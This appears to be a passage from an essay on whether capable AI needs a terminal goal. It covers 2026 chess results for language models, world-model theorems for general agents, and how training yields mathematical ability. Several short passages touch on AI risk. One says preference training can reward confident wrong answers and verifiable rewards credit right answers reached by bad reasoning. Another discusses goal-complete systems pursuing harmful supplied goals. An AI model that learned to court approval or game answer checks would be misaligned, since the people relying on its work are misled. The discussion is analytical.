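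In *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), 13 language models played each other in over 800 games. None could beat Maia-1100, a model that imitates amateurs rated about 1100, and some lost to random play. A small model that the team trained on chess played nearly as well as much larger reasoning models. This suggests that size and general ability are an inefficient substitute for training on chess.

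Chess puzzles are also hard for these models. Lesort and colleagues gave nine systems 559 puzzles from Lichess, listed the legal moves in every position, and counted a puzzle as solved only if every move was right. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 55 per cent. The others solved between 6 and 32 per cent, but most ran with little or no reasoning, so the test probably understates what they can do. Ruoss and colleagues' specialised network solved 95 per cent of a different set of puzzles without reasoning in words.

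### How strong the newest models are

Language models have improved quickly at chess since o3. Google DeepMind and Kaggle run Game Arena, a site where models play one another. In February 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest chess ratings there, well above the previous generation of Gemini models. Kelly, who works at Google DeepMind, says the models rely on pattern recognition and something like intuition, as people do, rather than calculating millions of positions as Stockfish does. Kelly's evidence is that the models mention familiar ideas such as pawn structure and king safety in their written reasoning. This shows that the models can talk about chess as people do, but their moves could still come from some other process.

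In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), each pair of models played 40 games. A model received the position and the record of the game but no list of legal moves, and it lost if it failed four times to produce a legal move. The Gemini 3 models needed a second attempt less than once in five games. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 needed more than five extra attempts in a typical game, mostly in its later stages, where memorised openings no longer help. A common mistake was a move that left the model's own king in check.

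The newest results are in *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which rated 39 models on ten games in November 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest chess rating, 1648, followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash with 1459 and GPT-6 Astra with 1437. o3 was rated 931, 717 points below Gemini 4 Carbon, which should therefore score about 98 per cent against it. A sceptic who relied on o3's results from 2025 would badly underestimate the best models of late 2026.

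The rating of 1648 can't be compared with a human rating, because Game Arena gives the weakest model in the table a rating of zero and measures the others from there. The four sets of ratings for general models also use different scales, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings in three of them show.

| Source | Highest-rated general model | Gemini 3.1 Pro | What the scale is tied to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolasani and colleagues | o3 (low effort), 758 | not tested | Engine levels matched to chess.com |
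| *ChessBench* | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1149 | 1149 | The benchmark's own scale |
| Plomecka and colleagues | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1648 | 1315 | The weakest of 39 models, set at zero |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2201 | 2201 | Leela networks matched to Lichess |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's chess ratings range from 1149 to 2201. On Lichess, 2201 would put it well above the average player, while 1149 suggests a casual one. Part of the difference comes from the rating scales and part from how each test presents the board and treats illegal moves. Separating the two would require running the same model under both sets of conditions.

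The figure of 1149 comes from *ChessBench* (2026), a commentary on the benchmark of that name. The commentary's byline is "Claude.ai", so a language model apparently wrote it. It argues that general models play badly because they do not keep an adequate internal model of the board, and that their illegal moves show this. Its main evidence is that one Claude Opus model made legal moves 8 per cent of the time on its own, but 73 per cent when given a list of them.

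The results in *ChessBench* support this argument less well than claimed. If losing track of the board were the main cause of weak play, the models that make the fewest illegal moves should be the strongest. But GPT-5.4 had the best legality score, 0.915, and only the fourth-highest rating, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rating with a legality score of 0.810. Giving a model the list of legal moves also spares it the calculation needed to find them. By the commentary's own account, its evidence can't distinguish a failure of that calculation from the lack of a picture of the board. Still, the best models make illegal moves that an experienced amateur would almost never make, which is a real weakness in systems that can explain the rules perfectly.

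### Uneven skill across games

A model's strength at chess is a poor guide to its strength at other games. In tests by Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro was the best chess player but lost 15 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per 100 hands at poker. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the weakest at chess, with a rating of 236 compared with Gemini's 1325, but won about 18 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-5.2 was the best at poker and fourth at chess.

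Poker involves hidden cards and chance, so this difference may not be surprising. But Plomecka and colleagues also found large differences between board games. Claude Opus 5 came sixth of 39 at checkers and sixth at Dots and Boxes, a pencil-and-paper game that requires careful counting, but only 26th at chess. All three games require looking ahead on a visible board. If these models applied a single look-ahead skill to every game, their rankings should be more similar across games.

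One explanation is that companies train their models on different games. Google's models take six of the first seven places at chess, perhaps because Google gave them more chess to learn from. The ratings can't show whether it did, so a high rank may reflect practice rather than general ability. Another possibility is that chess depends more on tracking the position accurately, since its six kinds of piece move in different ways, and some models are worse at this than others.

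There is also some common ability. Gemini 4 Carbon led at chess, checkers and Dots and Boxes, and had the best combined rating across all ten games. Kolasani and colleagues found a moderate correlation between their models' results at chess and at a difficult programming test. This may have the same explanation as the similar correlation between chess and reasoning in people. Training a larger model for longer tends to improve it at everything, so its chess and programming can both improve without skill at programming helping its chess.

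### Queen and the network inside it

In October 2026, three researchers at Princeton University released Queen, a language model that seems to play chess as well as a grandmaster. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) reports a rating of 2697 for Queen, compared with 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Queen is roughly a thousand times smaller than either. The median grandmaster's rating for fast games on Lichess is 2730.

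Queen is a language model joined to a chess network, not an ordinary language model that has become good at chess. The chess network, which reads the board, comes from the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero. It has 240 million parameters and plays very strongly without search. The language model is SmolLM3, a small general model with little chess in its training. The researchers added layers that let SmolLM3 use the Leela network's internal numbers as it writes, so Queen can produce a move with an explanation in English.

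The language model first had to learn what those numbers meant. Bhaskar and colleagues trained the connecting layers on questions such as which pieces are on a certain file, which checks are possible, and where the pieces would be after a given series of moves. They then showed the whole system about 8,400 explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol. At this stage it was rated 1782.

Seven further rounds of training raised it to 2697. In each round, the system suggested three moves in a position and analysed what could happen after each. Another language model combined the three analyses into one explanation of the original position. Stockfish's evaluations were used to filter out bad explanations, and the system trained on the rest. The process resembles AlphaZero's training, except that the search results are in words.

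To find out how much the engine's network contributed, the researchers removed it from the early version and gave the language model a written list of where the pieces stood. The rating fell from 1782 to 514. The model lost all 32 of its games, and 514 is the rating the method gives for that result, so its real strength could be anything below that. The version without the engine also never had the seven rounds of training that took Queen to 2697. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) is therefore a little misleading when it subtracts 514 from 2697 and concludes that the engine is worth 2,183 points.

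In a second test, which is more informative about transfer, the researchers kept the engine's network but skipped the questions that had taught the language model to read it. The rating was again 514, and the system avoided a serious mistake on the first move in only 1.3 per cent of tactical puzzles, compared with 73.9 per cent for the early version that had both the network and the training questions. So expert knowledge can be present in a system and available to its other parts, yet useless until the system has learned to use it.

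Queen's exact rating is somewhat uncertain. It comes from four games against each of eight engines, half of which ran on Leela's own software, and no games against people. By the formula that Kolasani and colleagues use for their error margins, 32 games leave an uncertainty of at least 120 points either way. That is much smaller than the gap of almost 500 points between Queen and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it makes the comparison with a typical grandmaster very rough. Novaknown also reports that the paper rates the Leela network alone at 2987, which is higher than Queen, even though Queen includes that network.

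However, in 1,000 positions with at least five good moves, Queen chose a different move from the Leela network 54 per cent of the time. Bhaskar and colleagues take this as evidence that Queen uses the network's information about the position but selects its own move. The figure is also compatible with Queen losing some of the network's judgement, since about 15 per cent of its choices were outside the network's top five.

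Playing chess and explaining it turned out to be partly separate skills. Queen plays better than it explains, while the reverse is true of the general models. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the explanations from 1 to 5 on how well they used ideas such as forks and pins, and gave Queen 2.76, Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.30 and itself 3.61. GPT-5.6 Sol isn't an impartial judge of its own work, but the researchers accept that Queen sometimes describes patterns that aren't on the board.

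### Bensinger's question in the light of these results

A single 2026 model can write programs, translate a letter and play legal chess well enough to beat many amateurs. Nobody had to make checkmate its terminal goal, or even its main training objective. Such models show that broad competence can exist without a chess objective, and they are evidence against the claim that a system must have winning as its own final goal to play well. They aren't, however, the kind of superintelligence Bensinger's rhetorical question was about.

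The evidence also partly supports Kruel. A network of 240 million parameters trained only for chess plays far better than general models thousands of times larger. Queen became strong by learning from that network, with Stockfish used to check what it was taught. Extensive training against an exact criterion of success is still by far the most efficient way to produce a strong chess player.

Chess remains a weak point for general models. In 2025, Kolasani and colleagues noted that models were approaching experienced professionals at mathematics and programming, but most could not reliably beat an opponent that played random moves. The best models have since become much stronger at chess, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was still over 500 points below the median grandmaster on the only scale here that allows a comparison with titled players. Gemini 4 Carbon is rated 333 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro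 on Game Arena's scale, but nobody has yet placed it on a human scale.

People's abilities are uneven too. Most mathematicians are mediocre at chess, and the children in Jerrim's trial who learned chess got no better at mathematics. But people are usually weak in a domain because they haven't practised it, whereas a language model may have read more about chess than any grandmaster and still move into check. The comparison with humans therefore supports Bensinger's view that general ability is possible, but it is a poor guide to where a machine will be strong or weak. Loosemore asked why anyone should expect a machine to fail badly in one domain while it excels in the others. Current models do fail in this way, which partly answers him, but they fail at chess because they lack ability, and he was asking about a machine that understood what people wanted and did something else.

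The general models also needed to be told what to aim for. For their poker tournament, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues consulted professional players and wrote instructions telling each model to maximise its expected winnings. They thought a model could otherwise reasonably have pursued something else, such as protecting its money or making the game entertaining.

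## Systems that take their goal as an input

The general models in the poker tournament took their goal from written instructions, and new instructions could have given them a different one. A chess engine has no input for a new goal. If a general system does well at whatever goal it receives, its ability can't come from having one particular goal.

### Intelligence as success at many goals

The best-known formal version of this idea comes from two AI researchers, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. After collecting definitions of intelligence from psychologists, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, concluded that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for it is

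$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game, a maze or a job. *E* contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. So an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one millionth.

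A program that plays perfect chess and does nothing else earns credit only for environments that are games of chess. Legg and Hutter compare Kasparov with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. Stockfish has the same weakness, since it can't play the chess variant Horde.

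Legg and Hutter needed a way to tell an agent its goal. Building the goal in would have limited each agent to one, and explaining it in words would have ruled out agents that don't understand language. They chose reward, which works as treats do for a dog. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins, and the player wins a dollar for guessing how many heads come up. With fair coins, the best guess is one, which is right half the time. If the organiser starts paying for wrong guesses instead, without saying so, the best guess becomes zero or two, because each is wrong three-quarters of the time. A player who learns from the payments will switch guesses, and so pursue the new goal without being told about it.

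Legg and Hutter admit that, in a narrow sense, the agent's goal is always to get as much reward as possible. Kruel could call that a terminal goal. But the measure only counts the reward an agent receives, so an agent that wants reward and one that merely has useful habits get the same score if they behave the same way. The definition is also no evidence that capable systems need goals, because Legg and Hutter built goals into it.

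Nobody can calculate the score exactly, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes it as a theoretical definition unsuitable for testing real agents directly. The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects this weighting. The objection has some force, because an agent that solves thousands of simple puzzles could outrank one that runs a hospital well. But some weighting is unavoidable, since nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments.

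### A policy with a place for the goal

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In a goal-conditioned policy the goal is one of the inputs, so the same system can pursue a new goal without retraining. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes such a policy as

$$a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid h_t,g)$$

The agent's action *a* at time *t* depends on its history *h*, everything it has observed and done so far, and on the task *g*. A household robot in the kitchen would go to the sink if *g* were "wash the cups" and to the cupboard if *g* were "feed the cat".

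A chess engine takes the position as an input, but its goal is fixed. A user can give Stockfish any legal position, but someone would have to change the code to make it try to lose, or to win without moving its queen. Fairy-Stockfish lets the user choose between the chess variants its programmers provided for, so in a small way it takes its goal as an input.

A goal-conditioned policy has a terminal goal in the sense that it aims to achieve whatever goal it receives, just as a satnav aims to find a route to whatever address the driver enters. But this doesn't support Kruel's view that capability depends on a specific goal like checkmate, because the aim of achieving whatever goal is received doesn't specify any particular outcome.

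### What success at many goals requires

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that a policy that can pursue many goals must have learned how its environment works.

The environment consists of states, actions, and fixed probabilities for the results of each action. It has no reward function, so no state is better than another until somebody gives the agent a goal. A goal is a sequence of states to reach or actions to take, each either immediately, at the next step, or eventually. A cleaning robot might have to get to the kitchen eventually and turn on the dishwasher at the next step. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, *n*. Goals can also offer alternatives. A maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

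The failure rate, δ, is relative to the best possible agent. If the best possible robot would succeed 80 per cent of the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard on every goal up to depth *n*.

Anyone who can put goals to such an agent and watch what it does can then estimate *P*, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another. The estimate, written with a hat, differs from the true value by no more than this:

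$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose a robot has a failure rate of 0.1 and pushes a sticking door that opens half the time, so *P* is 0.5. At a depth of 11, the expression under the root is 0.5 divided by 9, and the error is at most about 0.24. That bound is nearly useless, since the estimate could be anywhere between 0.26 and 0.74. At a depth of 101, the error is at most about 0.075.

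Long goals can make up for poor reliability. With a failure rate of 0.9, the robot is guaranteed to succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible one, but at a depth of 1,001 the error is still at most about 0.07. For rare events, though, the error can be larger than the probability itself. If the door opened one time in a hundred, the robot with a failure rate of 0.1 could be wrong by about 0.015 at a depth of 101. So an agent can be good at fairly long tasks and contain almost no information about rare events.

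### Reading the estimate from the agent's choices

The proof works by offering the agent bets. A researcher gives the robot a goal with two alternatives. The robot has to raise one arm and then push the door ten times. It succeeds if it raised its left arm and the door opens at most *r* times, or if it raised its right arm and the door opens more than *r* times. The arm it raises shows which alternative it has chosen.

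Suppose the door opens on 30 per cent of pushes. It then has a 62 per cent chance of opening more than twice and a 35 per cent chance of opening more than three times, so a perfect robot will raise its right arm when *r* is 2 and its left arm when *r* is 3. From this switch the researcher learns that the median number of openings is three, so *P* must be near 0.3. More pushes give a finer estimate but also make the goal deeper, which is why depth appears in the formula.

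An imperfect robot may switch in the wrong place when the two bets have nearly equal chances. If the door opened on 35 per cent of pushes, the bets at *r* = 3 would have chances of 51 and 49 per cent, and a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 could choose either.

The researcher gets the estimate entirely from the robot's choices, without looking inside the robot or counting how often the door opens, so the information must be in the robot's policy. The proof needs only these bets as goals, so the robot could fail at everything else.

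Richens and colleagues proved a second theorem about agents that only need to succeed at the next step. Even if such an agent is perfect, its choices need not reveal a world model. Suppose a robot has to open a door at once and can press one of two buttons. It only needs to know which button is more likely to work. It would make the same choice whether the buttons worked 90 and 80 per cent of the time or 2 and 1 per cent.

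This result doesn't apply to the chess networks that choose a move without searching, because the goal they succeed or fail at may be sixty moves away, even though they pick one move at a time. The first theorem doesn't apply either, because it requires success at many goals and these networks pursue only one. The good evidence that some of them look ahead comes from experiments on their internals rather than from either result.

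Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The researchers could still recover the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts. This suggests that good average performance may be enough to recover those probabilities, at least in a very small world.

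### The goal that the theorem presupposes

The theorem is good evidence that a system competent at many long tasks must know a lot about its environment. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't require explicit internal representations. Richens and colleagues think their result removes a main reason for trying to avoid world models. But the result contradicts Brooks less than it seems to, because the information may be spread through the policy rather than stored in an explicit model. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses the information to plan.

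The theorem also does not show that the agent has a goal of its own. Richens and colleagues explain their result by comparing it with two older procedures. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model of the environment. Inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a policy and a model. Their own method derives the model from a policy and a goal, so somebody has to know the goal before using it.

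Kruel's first claim was that a system needs a criterion of success to pick useful actions. The theorem can't prove this, because it assumes that every task comes with such a criterion. It also doesn't support his claim that the criterion must be the system's own terminal goal, since the researcher supplies the criterion and may change it for the next question.

### Agents that act at random or can't see everything

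The original theorem assumes that the agent can see the current state and always responds the same way to the same history and goal. It also assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that any state can be reached from any other. A single game of chess violates this last assumption because captured pieces don't come back, but a series of games satisfies it if the board is reset after each one.

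*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random. The failure rate must be below one half, because otherwise an agent could answer every either-or question by tossing a coin, which would reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker. For the door that opens half the time and a failure rate of 0.1, the error at a depth of 101 is at most about 0.12 instead of 0.075.

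Cifuentes also showed that the result holds when the agent can see only part of its environment, or none of it. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the goals have no time limit. A blindfolded robot can wander at random until it has pushed the door ten times. It needs knowledge only for its first decision, whether to raise its left or right arm. The researcher defines success by what actually happened to the door, so the robot can achieve the goal without ever finding out. Cifuentes points out that the result might not hold if the agent were penalized for taking too long, and that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it might not need to know the underlying world at all.

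Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, uses tests based on observations. In that setting, an agent's success no longer lets a researcher recover the hidden workings of the environment, but it does show that the agent's memory must distinguish situations that call for different predictions. Suppose two corridors look identical but only one leads to the exit. A robot that reliably bets correctly on where each leads must remember which one it entered. Nayebi requires success only on average, but this success guarantees only that the agent has learned what the tests cover. If no goal depends on the colour of the corridor's ceiling, the robot need not know it.

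The original theorem's standard of success may be too high for real systems. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that as goals get deeper, an imperfect agent that acts only on its current state and goal can't keep its failure rate below any fixed limit under 100%. The proof covers only agents without memory, which are at an obvious disadvantage when they must complete many sub-goals in order. But its practical lesson fits the uneven skills of language models. A model that shops online may fail because it can't log in, while not knowing most of the site's other pages makes no difference.

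Lu and colleagues therefore test an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time. For the door and a failure rate of 0.1, they guarantee an error of at most about 0.08 at a depth of 11, roughly a third of the original figure. But their procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can check an agent only where someone already knows that probability.

### Pointing the system at any goal

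Some people in the debate about AI risk call a system "goal-complete" if it can take an arbitrary goal and effectively steer the future towards it. The term is an analogy with Turing-completeness, the ability of a computer to run any program. In the mid-1970s an arcade game such as *Breakout* had circuits built for that game alone. Later games, and eventually microwave ovens and toothbrushes, used general-purpose chips with different software. On this view, today's specialised AI systems are like the *Breakout* circuit board, and general systems that accept any goal will replace them.

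If that is right, a system without a terminal goal isn't necessarily safe. Whoever supplies the goal could supply a harmful one, or a badly worded one like the one given to Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump. A goal-conditioned policy is much like Armstrong's planner with a replaceable utility function in this respect.

One objection relies on the no-free-lunch theorem. Averaged over every possible goal, including goals that specify the position of every atom in the universe, no system does better than one that acts at random. The usual reply is that people care about only a tiny, orderly part of this range, just as a computer is useful even though most of the programs it could run produce gibberish. The reply is convincing, but it means that "any goal" is an exaggeration and that the important question is which goals a system is good at.

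Another critic pointed out that a machine acting at random will eventually reach any goal it can reach, so it would be goal-complete under a loose definition. The actual definition rules this out with the word "effectively". Cifuentes's blindfolded robot shows why the word is needed, because wandering at random is a perfect strategy for the goals in that example if time is unlimited.

One engineer expected people to cut general AI down to a narrow version for each product and surround it with simple safeguards. The engineer's example was a tankless water heater whose designers didn't trust its chip to switch off the heating element, so they added a fuse that melts if the heater gets too hot. This is a good reason to doubt that every device will contain a system that takes any goal, but it's less reassuring about systems that people buy because they can do many different jobs.

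A developer can also train a general system to refuse harmful goals. Its behaviour would then no longer be goal-complete, but it would still have the knowledge it could use to pursue those goals. Richens and colleagues argue that success at a small set of simple goals can require enough knowledge of the environment to plan, in principle, for any well-defined goal. They suggest that this knowledge could also help with safety, because extracting an agent's world model would let people check its plans. So far they have extracted a model only for a world with 20 states. Even there, asking about each of the 2,000 possible transitions at 50 thresholds would take 100,000 questions.

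### When nobody supplies a goal

In Zhu's notation, a policy's behavior is undefined without the goal *g*, so in practice somebody has to decide what it does. Engineers might make a robot stand still until it receives a task, or have it return to its charging station.

Developers first train language models to predict the next piece of text, and a model at this stage has no separate input for a goal. If someone types "Explain castling to a beginner", it may explain castling, or it may add "Explain stalemate to a beginner", because the first line looks like part of a list of exercises. The model continues whatever kind of document the text appears to be, so it may play chess well when given the record of a strong game.

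Legg and Hutter considered whether an agent could be intelligent without any objective, but set the possibility aside because they thought such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences. A model that only continues text is a partial counterexample. Its continuations can show that it knows a lot about chess, although a person still has to decide what counts as a good continuation before scoring them.

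After training on instructions, the model treats the same words as a request and will normally explain castling. If the user types only "hello", it will usually return the greeting and ask how it can help, because it has learned a default for when it has no task. This default is a behavioural goal in a weak sense, but it is poor evidence that the model wants anything for its own sake.

Instructions can also be less precise than formally defined goals. Richens and colleagues define a goal as a sequence of states and actions, so whether the agent has achieved it is always a matter of fact. A user who asks for a better opening paragraph has given the model a goal too, but may not be able to say in advance what would count as success.

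## Learning where nobody has defined winning

Kruel raised the problem of undefined success in 2013, when he contrasted chess with mathematics. He wrote that both have unambiguous rules, but only chess has a clear definition of winning. One of his examples of a very vague aim was being better at mathematics than the prominent mathematician Terence Tao. He concluded that progress in AI depends partly on how hard it is to formalise a skill and what counts as success at it. His comment says that a chess program is harder to design than a mathematics program, but his reasons imply the opposite, which is presumably what he meant.

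This was a reasonable view at the time. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov sixteen years earlier, but computers had found only a handful of new theorems on their own. Since then, general models have become very good at mathematics, though their developers still have no definition of winning at it. They train the models in stages, each with its own, much narrower measure of success.

### What each stage of training measures

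In pretraining, a model works through a huge amount of text and predicts each piece, usually a word or part of a word, from what came before. Training reduces this quantity:

$$L=-\sum_t\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here *x* at position *t* is the piece of text that actually comes next, and *p* is the probability that the model, with its adjustable numbers θ, gave to it. Suppose the words "the square root of 49 is" in a textbook are followed by "7". A model that gave "7" a probability of 80 per cent adds 0.22 to the total, and one that gave it 10 per cent adds 2.30. To keep the total low over millions of worked solutions, a model has to learn a good deal of arithmetic and algebra. But correct mathematics lowers the total only where the writers got their mathematics right. If the text is a careless student's homework and the next piece is "8", training pushes the model towards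 predicting "8" in documents like that one.

Developers then train the model on what people prefer. Paul Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 how such preferences can replace a definition of success. They wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is awkward to describe in a formula but easy to recognise. A person compared about 900 pairs of short video clips and picked the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and the robot learned to do backflips as it was trained to get high scores from the reward model.

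With language models, people compare answers instead of clips. If the reward model gives two answers the scores *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Developers fit scores to people's choices between answers, so that a one-point lead means a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. They then train the language model to write answers that score higher. Some developers use another language model to make the comparisons, but in both cases training increases predicted approval. Someone who can't follow a proof may prefer a confident wrong one to a hesitant right one, and the model will learn from that choice just as it does from any other.

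Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards scores a model's answers by checking them instead of asking for approval. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) defines the reward as 1 if the answer matches a known correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. For programming, developers run the model's code against tests. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) also lists counting and reading text in images as uses, and notes that the method needs a verifiable truth to compare with.

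In a simple version, the model attempts each problem several times, earning a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training compares the attempts. If three out of eight are right, the average reward is 0.375. Training makes the steps in the three correct attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.625 (1 minus the average), and those in the other five less likely, with a weight of 0.375. If all eight fail, none beats the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. A right answer gets full reward even if the reasoning behind it was bad. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work that adds criteria to penalise such reasoning.

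Proofs need another kind of check, because there is no final number to compare. A mathematician can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. Training can then reward the model for any proof that passes. A chess program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength, but a theorem's difficulty doesn't adjust to the model's ability, so somebody has to provide easier theorems along the way. OpenAI did this in its early work on formal mathematics with a method called statement curriculum learning, and its models proved several competition problems, including two adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

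Each of these measures scores one piece of text, one answer or one proof, not mathematical ability in general. The finished model also need not represent the objective it was trained on. It might still come to value mathematics for its own sake, but the training can work without anyone giving it that goal.

Kruel could reply that verifiable rewards are many small checkmates. He would be right, but this would weaken his contrast between chess and mathematics. Mathematics as a whole has no winning position, yet a mathematician who wants to prove a particular lemma knows what would count as a proof. The mathematician can adopt proving the lemma as a goal, like winning one game at the chess club, and leave its place in a larger theory for later.

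### From 6 to 98 per cent on problems with known answers

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, has gone from almost unsolved to almost fully solved in little more than a year.

| Model | Tier 4 score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (high), July 2025 | 6.25% | original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original |
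| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | corrected |

The first score comes from Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a prediction market question that opened the day Epoch announced the tier. The next two come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and the last two come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

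Scores from before and after June 2026 aren't directly comparable, because the test changed that month. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which left 43. If the answers on file for all 19 had been wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62 per cent on the original test. Some of the jump from 38 to 83 per cent may therefore be due to the corrections. But errors in the old version can't explain a score of 97.6 per cent, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private.

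OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to part of it, so its models might have had an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's test of GPT-5.4 Pro showed no sign of this. The model solved 25 per cent of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55 per cent of those it couldn't, though with so few problems the difference could be chance.

FrontierMath's format is the more serious limitation for Kruel's argument. The model submits a short program that returns an answer, often a whole number, and gets one point if the answer is right. Mathematicians chose the problems and already knew the answers. The benchmark therefore shows how good models are at the part of mathematics most like chess.

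Epoch AI ran into the same limitation when it collected unsolved problems. It explains on its *FrontierMath* page on open problems that judging a mathematical paper takes a lot of work and even human experts make mistakes, so it looked for problems where a program could check a proposed solution. The first set leaned towards combinatorics and number theory because Epoch found the most problems of this kind there.

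### Proofs that people have to read

Written proofs are harder to mark. In June 2025 Tao said of using them in reinforcement learning that "you can't hire enough humans to grade those". The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* quotes this remark and reports that a month later an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without tools, and three former medallists marked them. OpenAI said the model was a general reasoning model with no specific training for the Olympiad. If that is right, it learned to write long proofs without anybody grading huge numbers of them by hand, although OpenAI didn't reveal how.

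Research proofs are even harder to mark. In February 2026 OpenAI published attempts at ten problems that professional mathematicians had set for AI systems. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) concedes that such proofs are hard to verify without experts. In August OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results on well-known open problems.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all produced by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most came from one fixed procedure, which used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing per result, and that OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems.

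*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines OpenAI's claims. The company says the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6 per cent of the problems posed. This is a low success rate, but the problems were open, and a mathematician who solved 6 per cent of the open problems in her field would be famous.

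It is unclear how many of the results are correct. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error had ruined an argument in one of them and the other two relied on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By 10 October OpenAI had repaired fourteen more, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at this level. The company calls the collection raw research data and warns that some results may contain errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve.

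About 42 per cent of the main results came with a complete Lean proof. This rules out a sign error of the kind that invalidated the three manuscripts, but it proves only the theorem as written in Lean. If the Lean version differs from the original problem, the proof may be correct and still leave the problem open. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the Lean versions matched the original problems.

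The risk varies widely between results. One manuscript concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros of interest have a real part of exactly ½. If correct, the model's proof shows that none has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a narrowing region. The Lean statement takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so Leech and colleagues see little room for a mismatch. Another manuscript, on whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two other results from the same release that nobody had confirmed.

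OpenAI's most famous result is its September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean proof, which a computer had checked, was different from the proof in the accompanying paper, which mathematicians were trying to understand. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different ones.

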